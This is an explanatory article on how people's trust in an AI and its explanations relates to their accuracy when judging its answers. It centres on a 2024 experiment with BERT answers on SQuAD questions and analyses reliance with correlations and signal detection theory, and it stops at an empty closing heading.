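# Whether trust in an AI and in its explanations goes with worse human performance on question answering

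## Trust, reliance and accuracy when people use AI answers

When people ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system a question, it often explains its answer. The answer may be wrong, so they have to decide whether to accept it. Researchers in human–computer interaction study that decision using questions whose correct answers they know, so they can count how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Many also ask participants how much they trusted the AI.

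In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had each participant judge eight AI answers. In one task, the participant read a question about the title Genghis Khan received posthumously, then a paragraph of history, then the AI's answer, "Founder of the Yuan dynasty." The explanation appeared below the answer. It was a second copy of the paragraph that highlighted the words a computer method had scored as most relevant, including "posthumously declared." The participant had to say whether the answer was correct.

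The AI's answer was wrong. According to the paragraph, Genghis Khan's son Ögedei took the title of Khagan and extended it to his father after his father's death. The same sentence says in brackets that people also posthumously declared Genghis Khan the founder of the dynasty. Someone who read only the marked words would find support for the AI's answer and could easily accept it.

### An attitude, a behaviour and a result

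Researchers distinguish trust, which is how a person regards an AI system, from reliance, which is what the person does with its answer. They distinguish both from accuracy, which is whether the outcome is correct. In everyday speech, people use "trust" more loosely and would say that a participant who accepts the AI's answer trusted it.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements, usually after the task. Pafla and colleagues took their statements from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, which offers five replies to each, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A typical item is "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well." Agreement with another, "I am wary of the [tool]", counts against trust. A person's trust score is the average over the items. Irons, Cooper and colleagues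 (2026) used a shorter scale of three statements, on whether participants could trust the AI tool, were confident in it and found it reliable.

These trust scores are rough measures. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their scale was unvalidated, though it borrows from validated scales. One item is about whether the person can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", which is closer to an estimate of accuracy than to a feeling. A trust score taken at the end of a task therefore partly reflects what the person concluded about the AI's answers during the task.

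Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or using the AI's answer, regardless of how much the person says they trust it. Irons and colleagues had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from science news articles, and measured reliance as the percentage of details each participant marked as correct. Task performance is the share of questions on which the person's final answer is right. On the Genghis Khan question, a person who says "yes" relies on the AI and gets the question wrong. If the AI had answered "Khagan", the same person could have said "yes" with the same level of trust and been right.

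Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI tends to make up facts and is bad at mathematics, but they still used it heavily. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". These students were choosing where to get help, not whether to accept a particular answer, so the study shows only that people may use a system even when they have little trust in it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice. They noted that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and that these ratings do not show whether people follow its advice in the right cases.

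### Calibrated trust

Research on automation distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, before today's AI systems existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In its account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it because they lack time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

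Lee and See were concerned with calibration, a term from earlier studies of automation for how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. They did not recommend that designers simply seek more trust. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capabilities, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

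In question answering, trust is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. Calibration is useful, but a person with calibrated trust may still not know which answers to accept. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 70% of the answers were correct, and they treated an acceptance rate of about 70% as appropriate. A person who accepts seven of every ten answers at random will, on average, accept 4.9 of the seven right answers and reject 0.9 of the three wrong ones. That makes 5.8 correct verdicts, fewer than the seven from accepting everything. Irons and colleagues therefore also examined the wrong answers separately. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and a person judging single answers needs something like it as well as calibration.

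### Four outcomes

A verdict on an AI answer has four possible outcomes:

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct verdict) | Underreliance (wrong verdict) |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance (wrong verdict) | Appropriate reliance (correct verdict) |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Terms vary between studies. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI advice on used-car prices, uses the terms "adherence" to advice and "overriding" it, and calls each correct, corrective or detrimental according to the result.

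Task performance is the share of verdicts in which the participant accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and very different behaviour can produce the same score. For example, suppose four of eight answers are right. A credulous participant who accepts all four right answers and three of the wrong ones gives five correct verdicts, and the three errors are all overreliance. A suspicious participant who accepts one right answer and rejects everything else also gives five correct verdicts, but the three errors are all underreliance.

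Mishra and colleagues caution that when people's accuracy improves, they may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may just be accepting more of it. The AI in their experiment was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75% without judging any of them. Researchers therefore compare how often people accept correct answers with how often they accept wrong ones. If both rates rise together, people have become more willing to accept the AI's answers. If the gap between the rates widens, people have usually become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

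*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It defines "false trust" as the share of the answers a person judged correct that are wrong. Despite its name, this is a measure of behaviour. It differs from a rate of overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that a person accepted. The credulous participant accepted three of four wrong answers, so their overreliance is 75%. They accepted seven answers in total, so their false trust is three out of seven, or 43%.

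### Judging an answer and answering with help

Participants in the Genghis Khan task judge an answer they are given, while participants in other experiments answer the question themselves with the help of an AI's response. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI. Kim and colleagues counted participants as relying on Theta when their final answer agreed with Theta's, and scored accuracy separately.

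Agreement is a less certain sign of reliance than a verdict is, because the participant might have given the same answer unaided. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run answered correctly, so few participants can have agreed with a right answer because they already knew it. This choice helps less with wrong answers, because when most people would guess wrong on their own, many will agree with a wrong answer from Theta without relying on it.

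A common remedy is to have participants answer alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked in steps of this kind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the AI as an adviser and the human as a judge who makes the final decision. Knowing the initial answer lets researchers define overreliance more strictly, as giving up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, and underreliance as starting with a wrong answer and failing to take up a correct one from the AI.

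*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, uses the strict count and reports low rates. The AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and people missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help. These figures are not comparable with acceptance rates from verdict tasks, because someone who starts with a wrong answer and then accepts a wrong answer from the AI counts as overreliant in the four-cell table but is left out of the strict count.

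The tasks also differ in what participants achieve by rejecting a wrong answer. If they only have to judge whether the answer is correct, rejecting it completes the task. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question also gives them the right one, but with an open question they still have to find it.

### Kinds of explanation

"Explanation" is used broadly here to mean anything that accompanies an answer to support it or make it understandable. Highlighted text, as in the Genghis Khan task, marks the words in a passage that bear on the answer. Researchers call the result a saliency map, and either a person or a computer method can produce one. A written justification argues for the answer in a sentence or a paragraph. For example, Theta's correct response to the question about Brazil gave the country's population as roughly 213 million of the continent's 440 million, or about 48%. A reasoning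 trace is the working that a language model writes out on the way to its answer, and some systems display a summary of it instead. Sources are links or passages that let the person check the answer against something outside the AI's own text. Kim and colleagues treat sources as distinct from explanations, and people can use the two differently.

A written justification need not describe how the AI arrived at its answer. Kim and colleagues state explicitly that their justifications give reasons why an answer would be correct and are not meant to describe the model's internal workings. In one condition, Pafla and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why a different model's answer was correct. Such justifications are as easy to generate for a wrong answer as for a right one.

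Experimenters often ask participants to rate how helpful each explanation was. Perceived helpfulness, like trust, is an opinion, and people can find an explanation helpful even when it led them to a wrong answer.

### What a correlation can show

With a trust score and a performance score for every participant, researchers can calculate a correlation coefficient, *r*, which ranges from −1 to +1. A positive *r* means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other, and a negative *r* means that they tend to score lower. Near 0 there is little or no straight-line relation between the two, and at −1 or +1 the scores fall exactly on a line. Pafla and colleagues found *r* = −0.38 between trust and performance and −0.26 between perceived helpfulness and performance. In both cases, higher ratings tended to go with worse performance, but there were many exceptions.

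Irons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between participants' trust in the AI and the share of its answers they accepted, but this does not show which caused the other. Trust may have led people to accept more answers. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted many answers may have inferred that the AI was accurate and therefore trusted it. They add that trust and acceptance may each increase the other. Explanations may also have raised both. One group saw an explanation written by a language model beside each answer, and that group scored higher than the others on trust and acceptance, which would by itself produce some correlation across the whole sample.

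If people who trust an AI more answer questions less accurately with its help, several explanations are possible. Trust may lead people to check less and let errors through, or people who catch errors may come to trust the AI less. Careful readers may also be both more accurate and more sceptical from the start. The explanation matters for system design because lowering people's trust would improve their accuracy only if trust were causing the errors.

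## The experiment that found the negative correlation

Pafla and colleagues tested which explanations best help people judge an AI's answers, and whether explanations made by people work better than those made by software. They predicted that the human explanations would do better on every measure, including trust and accuracy, and that almost any explanation would do better than the plain versions included for comparison. Most of these predictions failed. They then searched the data for the reason and found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to judge its answers less accurately. They had not predicted this correlation and called it surprising, so it needs more confirmation than a result they had set out to test.

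### The questions and the explanations

The questions came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a standard reading comprehension test for AI systems. Each question comes with a passage, and the answer is a stretch of words in that passage. The AI was BERT, a language model with about 335 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It answers by picking the words where the answer starts and ends.

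To find wrong answers, Pafla and colleagues ran BERT on the dataset's entire test set. On 364 questions, its answer shared no words with the accepted one. They left out faulty or politically sensitive questions and chose 40 with passages of 125 to 175 words, half of them because BERT had answered them incorrectly.

They then recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to answer some of these questions and explain their answers. The participants highlighted the relevant words in 74 cases and wrote an explanation in 82. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 copied or paraphrased the passage. Only six clarified something or ruled out a tempting alternative. For example, one passage gave school fees of up to £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and a participant explained that the larger figure did not apply to day pupils. Another nine argued for a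 wrong answer because the writer had misread the passage. The researchers later used misreadings like these as the explanations for wrong answers.

Two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, produced the machine highlighting. LRP starts from the model's output and passes its score back through the layers of the network, dividing it among the words of the input. The experiment used "conservative LRP", a version adapted to models like BERT. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves step by step to the real one, and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way. Both methods give every word in the passage a score, so their highlighting can look scattered. People had highlighted about 15 words on average, so Pafla and colleagues displayed only the 15 words with the highest scores. The machine highlighting still often differed from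 the human highlighting, with an overlap of about 21% over the full set of scores.

### Eight verdicts each

In the main experiment, 136 new participants (median age 28) each judged eight answers. Four were right and four were wrong, but the participants weren't told this. Each participant belonged to one of nine groups, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none. The five highlighting groups worked on one set of questions and the four text groups on another.

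Pafla and colleagues told all participants that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations, even where people had written them. They used this deception because people tend to trust a judgement more when they believe a human made it, which would have distorted the comparison. They debriefed the participants afterwards. Each explanation supported the answer beside it, whether that answer was right or wrong.

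Participants chose "yes" or "no" to say whether each answer was correct, and if they chose "no", they were asked to supply the correct answer. They then rated their confidence, the quality and helpfulness of the explanation, and the mental effort the question took. They received no feedback on their verdicts. Anyone who got all eight right earned a £0.50 bonus, meant to give the decisions some consequence. After the last question, participants filled in the scales for trust in the AI and satisfaction with the explanations.

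| What participants saw with the answer | Question set | People | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting by integrated gradients | Highlighting | 15 | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Highlighting by conservative LRP | Highlighting | 15 | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Highlighting by people | Highlighting | 16 | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Highlighting of the AI's answer only | Highlighting | 15 | 86 of 120 (72%) |
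| No highlighting | Highlighting | 15 | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Explanations written by people | Text | 15 | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Explanations written by ChatGPT | Text | 15 | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Extracts from the passage | Text | 15 | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| No explanation | Text | 15 | 87 of 120 (73%) |

### Most mistakes were accepted errors

Participants judged 515 of the 544 right answers correctly (95%), but only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%). Of their 290 mistakes, 261 were accepting a wrong answer. On average, a participant accepted nearly two of the four wrong answers, while at most about one participant in five rejected a right answer. Differences in performance between participants therefore came mainly from how many wrong answers they caught.

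The kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to performance. If the explanations had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance in about 28% of such experiments for the highlighting groups and 33% for the text groups.

The explanations did affect people's opinions. On a five-point scale, participants rated human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful than highlighting by integrated gradients. They also found explanations more helpful when the answer was right, and judged right answers faster and with less effort.

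### Three negative correlations

Pafla and colleagues correlated participants' performance with their trust, satisfaction and ratings of helpfulness. They reported 104 degrees of freedom, which for a correlation is the number of people minus two, so the results cover the 106 people in the seven groups that saw explanations. The 30 people in the two groups without explanations provided data on only performance and time.

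Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line relation with the other. The approximate 95% intervals below show the range of true correlations compatible with each observed correlation, given the sample size.

| Measure compared with performance | Correlation | Share of variance | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | −0.38 | 14% | −0.53 to −0.20 |
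| Perceived helpfulness | −0.26 | 7% | −0.43 to −0.07 |
| Satisfaction with explanations | −0.25 | 6% | −0.42 to −0.06 |

All three intervals lie below zero, but they are wide, so the true correlation with trust could be fairly weak or quite strong. Even at −0.38, trust accounts for only 14% of the variation in performance. If both scores followed bell-shaped distributions, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would be the less accurate one about 62% of the time.

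The intervals also treat the 106 people as one sample, although they came from seven groups that saw different material. The group with integrated gradients had the lowest average trust and the highest score, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between groups. Without explanations, people scored 79% on the highlighting questions and 73% on the text questions, which suggests that the text questions were slightly harder. If the text groups also trusted the AI more, the harder questions alone would have produced some negative correlation. Pafla and colleagues allowed for question difficulty and participants' skill when they analysed the ratings, but reported simple correlations with performance.

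### What the scales measured

Pafla and colleagues write in their abstract that performance correlated negatively with "trust in the AI model and explanations". Their trust scale concerns only the AI, and they used satisfaction and perceived helpfulness as proxies for trust in the explanations. The satisfaction scale, which also comes from Hoffman and colleagues, has statements on whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough. One statement mentions trust, but it is about whether the explanation lets the person judge when to trust the tool. Someone could find an explanation complete and useful and still doubt what it says.

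The trust scale had not been validated when Pafla and colleagues chose it, but it has since done well in a separate test. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, which performed well in some and badly in others. The scale's eight statements appeared to measure a single attitude, and people answered them consistently, with a reliability of 0.95 out of 1. Average trust was 3.55 out of 5 for a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and 1.73 for one that made obvious mistakes, such as saying the sky is brown.

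This removes much of the doubt about whether the scale measures trust, though the experiment probably used a slightly different version. Pafla and colleagues dropped a statement about how quickly the tool works, because the answers appeared at once. They list that statement under satisfaction, but it comes from the original trust scale.

The timing of the measurement remains a problem. Hoffman and colleagues designed the scale for people with considerable experience of a system and recommended measuring trust repeatedly, for instance after individual answers. Participants in the experiment reported their trust only once, after judging eight answers, so their trust scores may partly reflect errors they had noticed.

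### The dilemma of AI errors

Pafla and colleagues interpret the correlations through what they call the dilemma of AI errors. Designers usually want explanations to be clear and convincing, which helps when the AI's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, a convincing explanation may lead readers to accept a mistake that a poor explanation might have alerted them to. More convincing explanations can therefore make people less accurate, and designers cannot reserve them for right answers without already knowing which answers are right.

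On this account, participants who had high trust in the AI or a high opinion of its explanations checked the answers less thoroughly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a later fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. This too is a correlation, but it concerns what people used to reach their decisions, which Pafla and colleagues did not record.

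Their experiment could not test the dilemma directly. Every explanation argued for the answer it accompanied, and they deliberately left out the poorest human attempts. A direct test would have required showing some participants convincing explanations for wrong answers and others poor explanations for the same answers, then comparing how often each group accepted those answers. They recommend that future studies vary the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the answer separately.

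The ratings are compatible with the dilemma but do not establish it. Participants rated the explanations for wrong answers as less helpful on average, so at least some of them noticed that the support was weak. Someone who caught a wrong answer had good reason to rate its explanation low, which could produce a negative correlation between rated helpfulness and performance even if the explanations had not misled anyone.

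The comparison with the two groups that saw no explanation is also weak evidence that explanations did harm. Those groups gave 182 correct verdicts out of 240, or 76%, while the seven groups with explanations gave 616 out of 848, or 73%. Chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points in samples of this size.

Three of the same researchers and a fourth took a stronger position in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026). They cite the experiment among studies showing that explanations can persuade people without helping them and can increase overreliance on wrong answers. They argue that people need something they can test, such as a simple formula that a clinic uses to score patients. Staff can change one entry, such as a blood test result, and see exactly how the score changes. People can't test a chatbot's written reasons this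 way. The 2024 experiment supports this argument only indirectly, because none of its participants could question the AI or change anything to see what happened.

### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla and colleagues also suggest that people judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already expected. A reader who thinks certain words in a passage are important will approve of highlighting that marks those words, even if it reveals little about how the AI reached its answer. They call this tendency "explanation confirmation bias". A reader who has misunderstood the passage could become more confident in the mistake, because highlighting that fits it would look like good evidence.

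The researchers noticed the tendency in themselves. When they checked the machine highlighting before the experiment, they thought it was good if it marked the words they would have chosen and were frustrated if it did not. They also cite an earlier study by Katelyn Morrison and colleagues, in which explanations that agreed with participants' own assessments reassured them, whether or not those assessments were correct.

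Pafla and colleagues' main evidence from the experiment is that participants rated the quality of human highlighting above that of integrated gradients when the AI's answer was right, but not when it was wrong. The researchers take this to mean that readers broadly agreed on which words supported a right answer and gave higher ratings to the highlighting that marked them.

A simpler possible explanation is that participants preferred whatever helped them find the answer quickly. Human highlighting was compact and led the reader to the relevant part of the passage, while machine highlighting was scattered. Highlighting only the AI's answer was rated about as highly as human highlighting, which fits this explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask participants to mark the important words themselves before seeing the AI's highlighting, then check whether they gave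 higher ratings when the AI's highlighting matched their own. Pafla and colleagues did not do this. They nevertheless advise designers not to call such highlighting an explanation, and to offer it as a way of exploring a text.

### The least helpful explanations and the highest score

The results for integrated gradients seem to fit the dilemma well. Its highlighting received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw it scored highest, with 97 correct verdicts out of 120. They also spent longer on each question than people who saw human highlighting. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlighting made participants examine the answers more carefully, so they caught more errors.

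The difference in scores is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The group with integrated gradients scored nine percentage points higher than the group with human highlighting, but an approximate 95% interval runs from about −2 to +19 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the eight verdicts from each person as if they came from different people. The group without any highlighting gave 95 correct verdicts, only two fewer than the group with integrated gradients. If bad highlighting prompted closer reading, it helped hardly more than having no highlighting.

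The extra time is ambiguous too. It could reflect careful checking, or scattered highlighting might slow people down. Among the 40 people who answered questions and explained their answers in the first part of the study, those who spent less time on a question were slightly more likely to get it right, so time spent is a poor indicator of how well someone has checked a question.

The text groups do not show the pattern the conjecture predicts. Participants trusted the AI significantly more when they saw extracts from the passage than when they saw explanations by ChatGPT. Pafla and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's longer explanations may have taken more effort to understand or seemed more likely to deceive. Despite the difference in trust, each group gave 81 correct verdicts out of 120. If higher trust made people accept more errors, the group that saw extracts should have done worse, unless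 the extracts also helped in some other way.

With 15 people in each group, equal scores do not rule out a real difference. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect the effects usually seen in this field. They cite a review by Max Schemmer and colleagues that combined earlier experiments and found that adding explanations to AI advice changed performance by about 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with the usual 80% chance of success would take roughly 3,200 people in each group. The correlation with trust uses data from all 106 people, so it is more reliable than any comparison between groups.

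### An older model and a chosen error rate

BERT is an old model and much simpler than current chatbots. It copied its answers from a short passage that participants had in front of them, so a careful reader could check every answer in a minute or two. A chatbot writes its own answers, often without showing a source, so people may have to look elsewhere to find a mistake. The correlation could be different when checking is harder. The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake, and they could not ask the AI about answers they doubted.

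A more basic limitation of the experiment is that Pafla and colleagues selected the AI's answers so that half were wrong, which is not BERT's usual error rate. They acknowledge that participants needed some distrust to do well under these conditions, and that this may explain why people who trusted the AI less performed better.

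## How the AI's accuracy decides whether more trust helps or hurts

The 50% error rate that Pafla and colleagues chose cannot by itself explain their negative correlation between trust and performance. When half the AI's answers are wrong, a person who accepts more of them at random gains, on average, as many correct verdicts as they lose. Trust hurts performance at that error rate only if it increases acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

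### From acceptance to performance

Three quantities determine a person's performance: the AI's accuracy (*p*), the share of its right answers that the person accepts (*h*), and the share of its wrong answers that they accept (*f*). A correct verdict comes from accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so:

performance = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

In the 2024 experiment, *p* was 0.5, *h* was 0.947 and *f* was 0.480. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.947 + 0.5 × 0.520 = 0.73, which matches the participants' score of 73%.

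Suppose someone starts to trust the AI more and accepts more answers of both kinds. They gain *p* times the rise in *h* and lose (1 − *p*) times the rise in *f*. Their performance therefore falls only when:

(rise in *f*) ÷ (rise in *h*) > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

An AI gives one right answer for each wrong one at 50% accuracy, three at 75%, and nine at 90%. So with an AI that is right 90% of the time, more trust does harm only if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to the acceptance of right ones.

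People who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accept both at the same rate, *a*. The formula then simplifies to:

performance = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *a*

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive this line for people who accept or override an AI's recommendations, with a slope of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, accepting ten more recommendations in every hundred adds four correct decisions on average, and at 30% it removes four. At 50% the slope is zero, so people who judged at random would show no correlation between trust and performance, however much their trust varied.

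Participants in the 2024 experiment accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so more trust could raise their acceptance of right answers by at most 5 points, but of wrong answers by 52. If the average participant had started accepting everything, their performance would have gained about 3 points from the right answers and lost 26 from the wrong ones, ending at 50%. The negative correlation is plausible because half the answers were wrong and participants already accepted nearly all the right ones; both conditions matter.

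### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

How fast *h* and *f* rise depends on how well people can tell correct answers from wrong ones and on how readily they already accept answers. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, treats these as separate factors. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory with scowling faces. Angry people scowl more on average, but people also scowl when they concentrate, so a moderate scowl could mean either. An observer has to set a threshold for how strong a scowl must be before they treat the person as angry. If the threshold is low, they recognise most angry people but misjudge many calm ones. Raising it reduces those misjudgements but makes them miss more angry people. The more the two groups' expressions overlap, the more mistakes the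 observer makes at any threshold.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs for errors. For AI answers, the evidence is how convincing an answer seems. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones look good and some right ones look doubtful. The theory assumes that convincingness follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve for each kind of answer. In the simplest version the two curves have the same width, and two numbers then describe a person's verdicts:

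*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is zero when right and wrong answers look equally convincing. The threshold, *c*, is zero halfway between the centres, negative when the person accepts answers readily and positive when they are strict.

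For the 2024 experiment, *z*(*h*) is 1.61 and *z*(*f*) is −0.05, so *d′* is about 1.66 and *c* is about −0.78. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they accepted answers too readily, given that half were wrong. With the same discrimination and a neutral threshold, they would have accepted about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones and scored about 80% instead of 73%.

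The same model can show how people with this level of discrimination would do with a more accurate AI:

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if AI is 50% accurate | 70% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| As in the experiment (*c* = −0.78) | 95% | 48% | 73% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| More trusting (*c* = −1.3) | 98% | 68% | 65% | 78% | 92% | 95% |
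| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |

When the AI is right 50% of the time, every step towards more trust lowers the score. At 90%, the more trusting person does better than the average participant. Starting from the average participant's threshold, slightly more trust lowers the score if the AI's accuracy is below about 79% and raises it if the accuracy is higher. Above about 91%, the average participant would score higher by accepting every answer without checking, because checking would lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

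These figures are illustrative and depend on several assumptions. They pool the verdicts of all 136 participants on all the questions, which makes discrimination look worse than it was for a typical participant if participants had different thresholds. One pair of acceptance rates also cannot show whether the two curves have the same width, and if they don't, the switch could come at a different accuracy. Even if we treat every verdict as independent, sampling error alone means the switch could come anywhere between roughly 73% and 83% accuracy.

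The model also holds a person's discrimination and threshold fixed when the AI's accuracy changes, but in real people both may change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly came to rely too much on highly accurate automation and too little on less accurate automation. Finally, the model treats trust only as a lower threshold, so it leaves out any link between scepticism and reading skill.

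### When one mistake costs more than the other

The calculation so far treats both mistakes as equally bad, as the scoring in the 2024 experiment did. Outside experiments, one is often worse than the other. Someone who rejects a correct drug dose may lose a few minutes looking it up, but accepting a wrong one could harm a patient.

Some of the errors that people miss matter far more than others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) comes from the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. Under the test's first grading rules, a candidate who leaked private information scored no lower than one who left a placeholder in the finished work. After trials with simulated candidates, the designers changed the rules so that a leak always keeps that piece of work below the basic standard.

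Signal detection theory has a formula for the best threshold when costs differ. It is a general result, and *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study in monkeys, uses it to work out how biased an animal's responses ought to be. If accepting a wrong answer is *K* times as costly as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is:

best *c* = ln[*K* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

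A higher *K* makes the best threshold stricter, and a higher *p* makes it more lenient. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, and the AI is right half the time. Someone who tells right answers from wrong ones as well as the 2024 participants did should then accept only about 45% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones. The accuracy at which more trust starts to help the average participant rises from 79% to about 95%. If rejecting a right answer is instead twice as bad as accepting a wrong one, perhaps because the alternative is a long search, that accuracy falls to about 65%.

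An AI that is right 90% of the time can justify more trust for settling a pub quiz and less for checking a prescription, even when the same person judges both answers equally well.

### The answers a person is unsure about

People accept obviously right answers and reject obviously wrong ones whether or not they trust the AI. A slight increase in trust changes their verdict only on answers they had found not quite convincing, which they now accept. The added trust therefore helps if more than half of those answers are right and hurts if fewer than half are, assuming that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one.

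In the signal detection model of the 2024 experiment, only about 21% of the borderline answers were right. That share would have been half if the AI had been right 79% of the time overall, and about 71% if it had been right 90% of the time. In the model, more trust therefore starts to help rather than hurt once the AI's accuracy passes 79%, because most borderline answers are then right.

In the model, the AI is as accurate on questions the user finds hard to judge as it is on the rest, but its errors may cluster in the hard-to-judge ones. Suppose someone asks 100 questions and can easily confirm 80 of the answers, all of which are right. They cannot judge the other 20, of which only 8 are right. If they accept all 20, they finish with 88 correct verdicts, and if they reject all 20, they finish with 92. The AI's overall accuracy of 88% would suggest that more trust is safe, but more trust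 hurts here because the AI is right on only 40% of the answers the person cannot judge.

An AI's accuracy can be much lower in cases where people have doubts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 judgements with AI advice, for example on skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether online reviews were genuine. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall. It disagreed with the person's own judgement in about a third of cases and was right in about 62% of those, compared with about 85% of the cases where they agreed.

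More trust would have helped these people, even though the AI was right in only 62% of their disagreements with it. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The performance formula therefore gives them 52% on the disagreements, compared with 62% if they had always switched. They were much more reluctant to switch than Pafla and colleagues' participants, so there were many more correct AI answers they could have accepted. The gap between people's accuracy and the AI's was widest for hotel reviews, where people working alone spotted fakes 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have closed much of the gap by taking more of the AI's advice.

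Most of the AI systems in those datasets were specialised classifiers, and the one for hotel reviews was a simple model trained on word counts. Current chatbots are different, and no single figure describes their accuracy, because it depends on what people ask. They are probably right on far more than 79% of everyday factual questions, so somebody who checks answers as the 2024 participants did would usually gain from trusting them more on those questions. But people can often confirm everyday answers from what they already know. They have more difficulty with obscure facts, recent events and specialist subjects. Predicting the effect of trust there would require knowing the AI's accuracy on the particular answers that people remain undecided about.

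### Results with more accurate AI

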